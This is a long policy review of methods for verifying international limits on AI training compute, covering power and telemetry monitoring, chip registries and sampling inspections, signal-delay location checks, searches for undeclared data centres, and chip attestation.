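Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect hidden training. Their method was 98.2 per cent accurate across nine types of chip, but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. It needs no extra sensors, but the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them.

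Both classifiers learned from examples of training, and a developer might disguise training in a way the examples don't cover. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only an operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200 running a small model, the check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows containing hidden training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 test episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, it depends on honest reference recordings, and Kimpson showed that an operator who corrupts them can defeat the monitor without setting off an alarm.

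Putting a sensor on every chip would be a large undertaking at a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a signal of training in a whole facility's power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar to track it.

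In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second, which rules out ordinary billing data. With the most effective disguise, 13 per cent of runs still escaped detection after a full day, but in a small experiment the disguise raised the compute needed to train a model by 93 per cent.

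Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. Other repetitive workloads, including some kinds of inference, could also trigger it, and equipment that smooths a site's power demand could weaken the signal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge.

The coarseness of power readings is partly an advantage for a prover with secrets to protect. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verification, suggests that power readings could suit agreements between states because they are less likely to leak commercial information.

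### How much work a power reading leaves unexplained

A verifier might also compare a site's measured power with the work its operator declared and treat any excess as a sign of hidden computing. This is difficult because operations vary in how much energy they use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia A100s, mostly because of the number format. Even in 16-bit arithmetic, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values in the calculation.

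Suppose an A100 does declared 16-bit work at 42 per cent of its peak speed. That work alone could draw anything from 144 to 287 watts, and the chip's background power can vary by another 41 watts, so the verifier cannot account for up to 184 watts. At the lowest energy per operation measured for hidden work, 184 watts would be enough to power hidden operations at 1.16 times the chip's peak 16-bit speed.

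This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once. The researchers constructed a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity. With much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work and measure its power use, the verifier could reduce the worst case to 0.059.

At the largest sites, even a perfect energy reading is consistent with many different workloads. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which could perform about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The same electricity use could come from one training run of that size, 34 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or three months of answering users' questions. Energy data can rule out much more at a small site. A developer with a 5 MW supply and H100s at the same utilisation would need more than two years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

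## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

A verifier could count AI chips as they leave the factory and follow them to the data centre. This would show how many chips a site holds much more exactly than the rough estimates possible from cooling towers and power meters. The count would limit what a developer could plausibly claim or hide.

### A supply chain with few firms

Only a handful of firms can carry out the main steps in making a leading AI chip, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the logic needs beside it to supply it with data. TSMC also dominates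 the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into one unit.

Inspectors at a few packaging plants could therefore count nearly all leading AI chips. They could check the count against memory makers' sales, because each chip design uses a fixed number of memory stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today or in the next few years. However, production may not stay this concentrated, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the period in which governments can take advantage of the concentration is already narrowing.

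Chips become harder to follow once they leave the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. A few large distributors also supply many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips.

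### What a chip registry would record

A registry would record each chip's owner and location from the factory to the data centre. The manufacturer would enter the chip's serial number before it left the factory. At each sale, the seller and the buyer would both report the number, so that the two reports could be checked against each other. When the chip was installed, the buyer would add the data centre's address, and an inspector or an electronic check would confirm that the chip was there. The owner would have to update the entry before selling or moving the chip, and the registry's operator could refuse a transfer to anyone outside the scheme.

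The last entry is the easiest to abuse, because an owner who could remove chips from the registry simply by reporting them broken could report working ones too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. The registry's operator would need to collect the dead chips or watch the owner destroy them, and to question any owner whose failure rate was several times higher than everyone else's.

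Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, set up a central registry of exported chips. BIS already has records of who bought chips and how many, but these records show cumulative shipments, not what is at each site now. Including re-exports between foreign countries would require help from governments that may not want to give it.

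### Checking a registry by sampling

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip to find out whether a registry is accurate. If they choose chips at random, the probability of finding at least one missing is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a share f of registered chips are missing and inspectors check n chips chosen at random, each chosen chip has a probability of 1 − f of being where it should be, and the probability that all n are in place is (1 − f)^n. If 1 per cent are missing and inspectors check 300, this probability is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The size of the registry hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

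For a limit on training, though, the number of missing chips matters more than the share. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 3,200 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. In a registry of 320,000 chips, that is 1 per cent, and 300 inspections are enough. In a registry of 10 million, it is 0.032 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 9,400 chips for the same chance of noticing that chips are missing.

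The formula also assumes that every inspection gives the right answer. If the owner can fool inspectors in half of the inspections that should find a chip missing, the chance of finding the 1 per cent gap with 300 inspections falls to 78 per cent. Inspections can also raise false alarms. If an owner forgot to record a year of ordinary replacements, about 0.45 per cent of its chips would appear to be missing, and 300 inspections would find at least one of them 74 per cent of the time. A single missing chip is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

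### How many chips have known owners

No such registry exists, but Epoch AI has estimated who owns the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78 per cent, to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

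The ownership figures come from data that Koopmanschap and Barten date to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown since. Outsiders have also become better at finding the data centres. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their paper, Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips. In December 2026, it estimated that the sites it had located held 46 per cent of computing capacity.

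Many of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary companies and universities that have never had a reason to publish their purchases. A government that could demand sales records from Nvidia and its resellers would presumably identify many of these owners. But a developer would need only a small fraction of the untraced chips to break a rule. The 3,200 H100s in the example above are about 0.1 per cent of 3.36 million.

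### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions include no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine the restrictions. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* bases this partly on China's long history of obtaining restricted US technology, which has rarely led to penalties. It also cites incentives, since US chips perform better, are in greater supply and have more mature software than the chips Chinese laboratories can buy legally. These arguments make large-scale smuggling likely, but the number of smuggled chips can't be calculated from them.

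Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged scheme included deceiving inspectors who visited a site after the real equipment was gone. They recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people showing them round, look for signs of tampering and check that the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, because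 a serial number on a label is much easier to forge.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip with such a key can also help to prove where it is. Satellite navigation is of little use for this, because GPS signals are often too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged timing a signal to be the most promising approach.

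In this method, a trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that nobody recorded the reply earlier. The server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

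Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 1 ms after the server sent the number, the signal has covered at most 300 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 150 km away. It is probably closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. Every 0.1 ms that these factors add to the reply time raises the calculated maximum distance by 15 km.

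A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. For export controls, a fairly quick reply is often enough. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. A chip there could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in under 12 ms, so any chip that does is outside China.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and running the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the check on H100s. It works only once the owner has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect a diversion during shipping or storage.

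Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that a capable smuggler could fake a chip's location. They suggest registering each chip at a specific site and placing more landmark servers near countries where diversion is likely. Someone with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small quirks in its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

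### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence service in 2025. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, and Nvidia uses cryptographic checks to confirm that the chips are genuine. The service estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software can only monitor chips, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a chip it discovered had been smuggled to China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out.

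Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was optional for customers at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

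Nvidia's location verification tool covers 100,000 GPUs, a small number compared with the world stock of more than 20 million H100-equivalents. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chip models covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused. The signed identity checks work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100.

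Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that signal-delay checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report that Voltgrid News relays. The Center for AI Safety, which supports mandatory location checks, gives a figure of about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which data centre it is in within a city.

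The arrangement is also designed for US export controls. China would have little reason to accept it as evidence in a US-China agreement while a US company controlled the keys and the servers.

### Location checks in US law

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. An early version gave companies 180 days to add location verification, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose the method. The department could require signal-delay checks, or only periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for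 them. The sampling formula would then not apply.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Nvidia has also campaigned against "kill switches" in its chips, but the Center for AI Safety quotes a clause under which the bill must not be interpreted as requiring them.

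By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The final text had not yet been published.

Leaders agreed to add two other measures alongside it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which could help keep the supply chain concentrated enough to monitor. China had already denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

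A location check cannot show who is using a chip, and a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. The Commerce Department issued rules on this kind of remote access in November 2026. Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The AI Overwatch Act also covers remote access.

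### Methods available within a year

Avellar and Grunewald used their own judgement to rate and compare ten ways of checking chip exports, all of which they think the US could introduce within about a year.

| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Not invasive |
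| On-site inspection | Compares chips with the serial numbers on record | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Watches through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video walkthrough | Directs staff who carry a camera round the site | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Tells the owner to send in a particular chip | High | Relatively invasive |
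| Signal delay | Times the chip's signed replies | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Looks for hidden owners behind a buyer | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of customer checks | Reviews whether the exporter did them properly | Medium | Not invasive |
| End-use cross-check | Compares the stated use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive |
| Audit of cloud capacity | Examines how much computing power each customer received | Medium | Relatively invasive |

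On-site inspections take the most labour, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. They therefore recommend relying on signal delay for routine monitoring and sending inspectors only to sites that are high-risk or where something looks wrong. Private auditors could do much of the work, but the US has no system for accrediting them.

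One proposal is for BIS to make random return requests. It would pick a serial number from the registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. The requests would not disrupt the owner's work much, since recalling 300 of 100,000 chips in a year would remove fewer than the 450 or so that the owner would replace anyway. However, the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

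Only the last two methods in the table deal with what customers do with their chips, and neither examines the computation itself. Detecting an undeclared run on registered chips would take other evidence, such as activity logs kept on the chips.

### Chips sold before tracking began

The largest gap in any registry would be the chips that owners bought before it existed. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip entered the registry at the factory, a verifier would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start, because no unregistered chips could be added later. Most existing chips would enter the registry through their owners' declarations. Sampling can't show whether those declarations are complete, since inspectors can draw only from registered chips.

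At a failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year, more than 95 per cent of the old chips would still work after ten years, so waiting for them to wear out would not solve the problem soon. They would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as newer chips arrived, but 3,200 hidden H100s could still perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A verifier could estimate how many chips were unaccounted for by comparing manufacturers' past sales with owners' declarations. It would then have to find the buildings that held them.

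## Finding data centres that nobody declared

Undeclared chips are useful only if somebody houses, powers and cools a large number of them, so searching for them mostly means searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe finding undeclared chips as one of three tasks facing any agreement that limits AI training. The parties must prevent anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find the existing chips that their owners did not declare. The eight proposals they compared focus most on chips already under monitoring.

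In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to relying on searches for secret data centres, but tracking would not account for chips sold before it began.

### What a site shows from outside

The most distinctive sign of a data centre is a cooling plant that is unusually large for its building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket, and give off about 10 MW of heat. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a supermarket-sized building is therefore unusual. If the site also has backup generators and a substation, it is even more likely to be a data centre.

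Data centres also draw nearly the same power around the clock, while offices and shops use much less at night. The utility's records would show this difference. A data centre may also stay at a nearly constant temperature all day, so Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for it with infrared satellites. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, told DataCentreNews UK that its images have a resolution of 3.5 metres by day or night.

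Data centres take months or years to build, and even low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellites show land being cleared and buildings going up, as Epoch AI explains. Deliveries and staff also leave traces. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site. News reports and social media posts could also reveal one.

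Public searches generally start from such written traces and use satellite images to fill in the details. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. Large companies mostly have no reason to hide their sites, so Epoch AI's success in mapping them is weak evidence that it could find a secret one.

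### Sites of three sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site could be before each detection method stopped working. They allow about 1 kW per chip, less than the 1.4 kW used earlier to estimate a whole site's consumption. The training times below assume 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP | Visible cooling equipment | Other places with a similar electrical load |
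|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

If a data centre has the capacity of 10,000 H100s, its cooling plant can be seen in satellite images, and electricity records can narrow the search to a list of suspected sites short enough to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. The list would also include factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines.

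A data centre with 1,000 chips doesn't need cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and many hospitals and hotels have them too. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres draw at least 1 MW, and many other businesses use as much electricity just as steadily.

A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Its cooling units are a type found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings, and its electricity use is also ordinary. Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, but only on the outside, and they need access to the airspace.

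How much these small sites matter depends on the limit the verifier enforces. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the highest limit, but only three days to reach the lowest. Even 1,000 H100s could reach the lowest limit in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect limits to fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

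Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places could carry out a large run together, so a verifier can't dismiss a site just because it is too small to break the limit alone.

### A satellite image classifier

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes largely from one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

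Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure is based on one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

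A program's success at recognising known data centres also doesn't show how well it would search a whole country. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to tell data centres from other industrial buildings in visual satellite images, and think the images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. Someone would still have to check each lead by other means, preferably by going inside.

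### How large a hidden cluster could be

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner is trying to hide it, they think a verifier could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They describe this second judgement as highly uncertain because researchers have barely studied concealment.

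Chip accounts provide a separate limit, because nobody can hide more chips than are missing from the accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company. They expect investigators could trace most of these, leaving about a million untraced.

That limit is loose, because a million H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in seven hours, or 10^27 in 29 days. But in one place they would make a site about as large as xAI's Colossus 2, which would be extremely hard to hide, so an owner would have to spread them over many buildings. The accounts limit the total number of hidden chips and satellites limit how many can be in one place, but neither rules out a few dozen medium-sized sites.

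Smuggling estimates also indicate how many chips can go unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock. However, many of these chips may be running in ordinary data centres whose owners don't want to disclose where they bought their hardware, rather than in secret ones.

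A more optimistic estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and they could trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records. The remaining 1.5 per cent of the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten counted would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, compared with their own figure of a million, or about 5 per cent. Much of the difference may arise because Plan A assumes that both governments cooperate and open their companies' records.

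The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the group's plan can tolerate some hidden chips. A strict ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP could not tolerate them, because 300,000 H100s could complete a run that large in a day. The group writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members disagreed about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain about them.

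### Data centres on the seabed

A state might try to hide a data centre on the seabed, where the water provides free cooling and satellites can't photograph it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The study found that power and cooling would be manageable. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, and existing submarine cables carry much more. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But Natick drew only 240 kW and contained no GPUs (processors such as the H100). The cluster would need 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, and nobody has independently verified a fully submerged pod that large.

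Repairs would be the main obstacle to running a hidden data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A cluster of 100,000 would stop far more often. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by cleaning or reconnecting an optical cable, which they can't do inside a sealed pod. Teague and colleagues think only a well-resourced state that cared more about secrecy than cost or speed would attempt such a project.

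Once running, the cluster would be hard to detect. In most open coastal waters, its heat would disperse and warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Its transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 Hz, and an underwater microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. The verifier would usually have to place the microphone inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same tone, so the verifier would probably also need a sonar survey to confirm what it had found.

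Building the underwater cluster would be much more conspicuous. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay large enough power cables. Satellites can track these ships and watch the few shipyards that can make large pressure vessels. This works only if somebody is watching during construction, though frequent repairs would probably bring ships back to the site and create more chances to detect it. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a data centre on land, where construction attracts less attention and technicians can reach the equipment.

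### Intelligence services, purchase records and people

States don't need permission to watch each other from space. Arms control treaties call a state's own satellites and sensors "national technical means". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections. A verifier could similarly use images of suspected data centres to justify a request to visit them.

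Intercepted communications would probably reveal limited information. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network, so little of it passes over outside lines that an intelligence agency could monitor. Sensors that detect vibrations, sound or electromagnetic emissions could help with underground sites, but they have to be close to the target, which makes them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

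Records of equipment purchases could reveal a data centre whose chips were already unaccounted for. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring sales of the equipment needed to build and run data centres. One published design for 8,192 chips uses 292 network switches, according to Teague and colleagues. A large site also needs transformers and cooling units. Customs and payment records could show who bought this equipment. Most of it has other uses, though, so a purchase is much stronger evidence when it matches a suspicious building or unexplained electrical load.

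People may be the best source, because somebody has to build the site, maintain it and run the training. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims. However, a site with 100 chips employs far fewer people than one with 100,000, so this source also becomes less useful as sites shrink. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human agents will become more important as AI fills other channels with noise and disinformation. But it also notes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make agents harder to recruit and meet.

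Undeclared chips could also be inside a declared data centre. To find them, Baker and colleagues suggest adapting an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. At a data centre, inspectors would look for rooms missing from the plans.

Some strategists would rely on intelligence gathering even without an agreement. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rival states would deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A data centre would be hard to threaten if the rival state hadn't found it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

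### Is detection the weakest part?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as limits on compute fall. If verifiers can't tell what monitored chips are doing, they can switch those chips off, but they can't do that to a data centre they haven't found. If they can't track new chips, governments can halt production at the handful of factories that make them. Smaller sites are also harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, whereas a lower limit doesn't make a known chip harder to monitor.

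Part of this argument depends on how they define success. They count the monitoring of known chips as solved because a complete shutdown would work as a last resort. But companies and governments would be very reluctant to sign an agreement that shut down the world's data centres whenever monitoring proved inconclusive. Most proposals would let permitted work continue, which requires reliable checks on what each chip is doing. To reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP at hidden sites, a cheater would need about 100,000 H100s for ten months, so those checks could easily be a weaker part of the system than the search for hidden sites.

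Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining methods should improve the search. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a site, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance. The chances aren't independent for a deliberately hidden site, however, because an owner careful enough to avoid one method will probably have prepared for the others.

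Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine legal or commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Either problem could defeat an agreement before the technical limits of detection mattered. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and other general-purpose chips, which would make the search harder if developers could use them for forbidden training. They don't recommend concentrating research on detection, because progress on the other two tasks may be easier.

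## Signed reports and activity logs from the chips themselves

A verifier that has found a developer's chips still doesn't know what they have been computing. The chips could supply that information, because every operation in a training run takes place on them. But the developer owns the chips and controls the building and most of the software, so the verifier needs a way to tell a chip's own report from one the developer has made up.

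### How a chip proves its identity

An attestation is a statement about a device's identity and software, which the device signs with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Producing a valid signature should be impossible without the private key.

At the factory, the maker permanently sets a private identity key in each chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Whenever the chip starts up, it computes hashes, called measurements, of its settings and its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. An Nvidia chip then generates a separate attestation key and signs the public half with its identity key, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains.

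To get a report, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines the number with its measurements and signs the result. The random number prevents the owner from resending an old report, as it does in the location checks that time a chip's reply. The verifier checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates back to the maker. It then compares the measurements with the values that approved firmware should produce.

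According to the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the report from an Nvidia chip contains 64 measurement records and identifies the firmware and driver versions. The verifier downloads a signed file of reference values for those versions from Nvidia. If any measurement doesn't match its reference value, the chip is not in the expected state.

### What Nvidia's chips attest today

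Nvidia's attestation is part of confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data and isolates programs so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter them. It mainly serves customers who rent chips and don't want the cloud company to see their data or models. The server's main processor can produce a similar report on the software the customer loaded at launch.

A successful check shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product running the approved firmware version in confidential mode. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the check doesn't show where the chip is. It also doesn't show which model the chip is training or how many operations it has performed.

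The slowdown from running in this mode is fairly small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with the protection on and off. The server had eight Nvidia B200s, which are newer than the H100. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed, and training lost 10 to 13 per cent because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged. At that rate, a 90-day run would take at least ten days longer. Both researchers work for a company that specialises in confidential computing, and they did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack. They also measured only one server, while a large run uses thousands. They expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect efficiently.

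### From a genuine chip to a claim about training

To support a compute claim, the chip would also need a meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that counts clock cycles or another sign of activity and signs the total. Cycles are relatively easy to count, but they give only an upper limit on FLOP because a chip doesn't do useful arithmetic on every cycle.

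The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers adapting them the cheapest option but also the weakest against cheating, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and firmware can access them. Another difficulty is that confidential mode disables the usual tools for tracing a chip's work, since detailed traces could leak the customer's data. A meter would need permission to observe that work and would have to reveal only a total.

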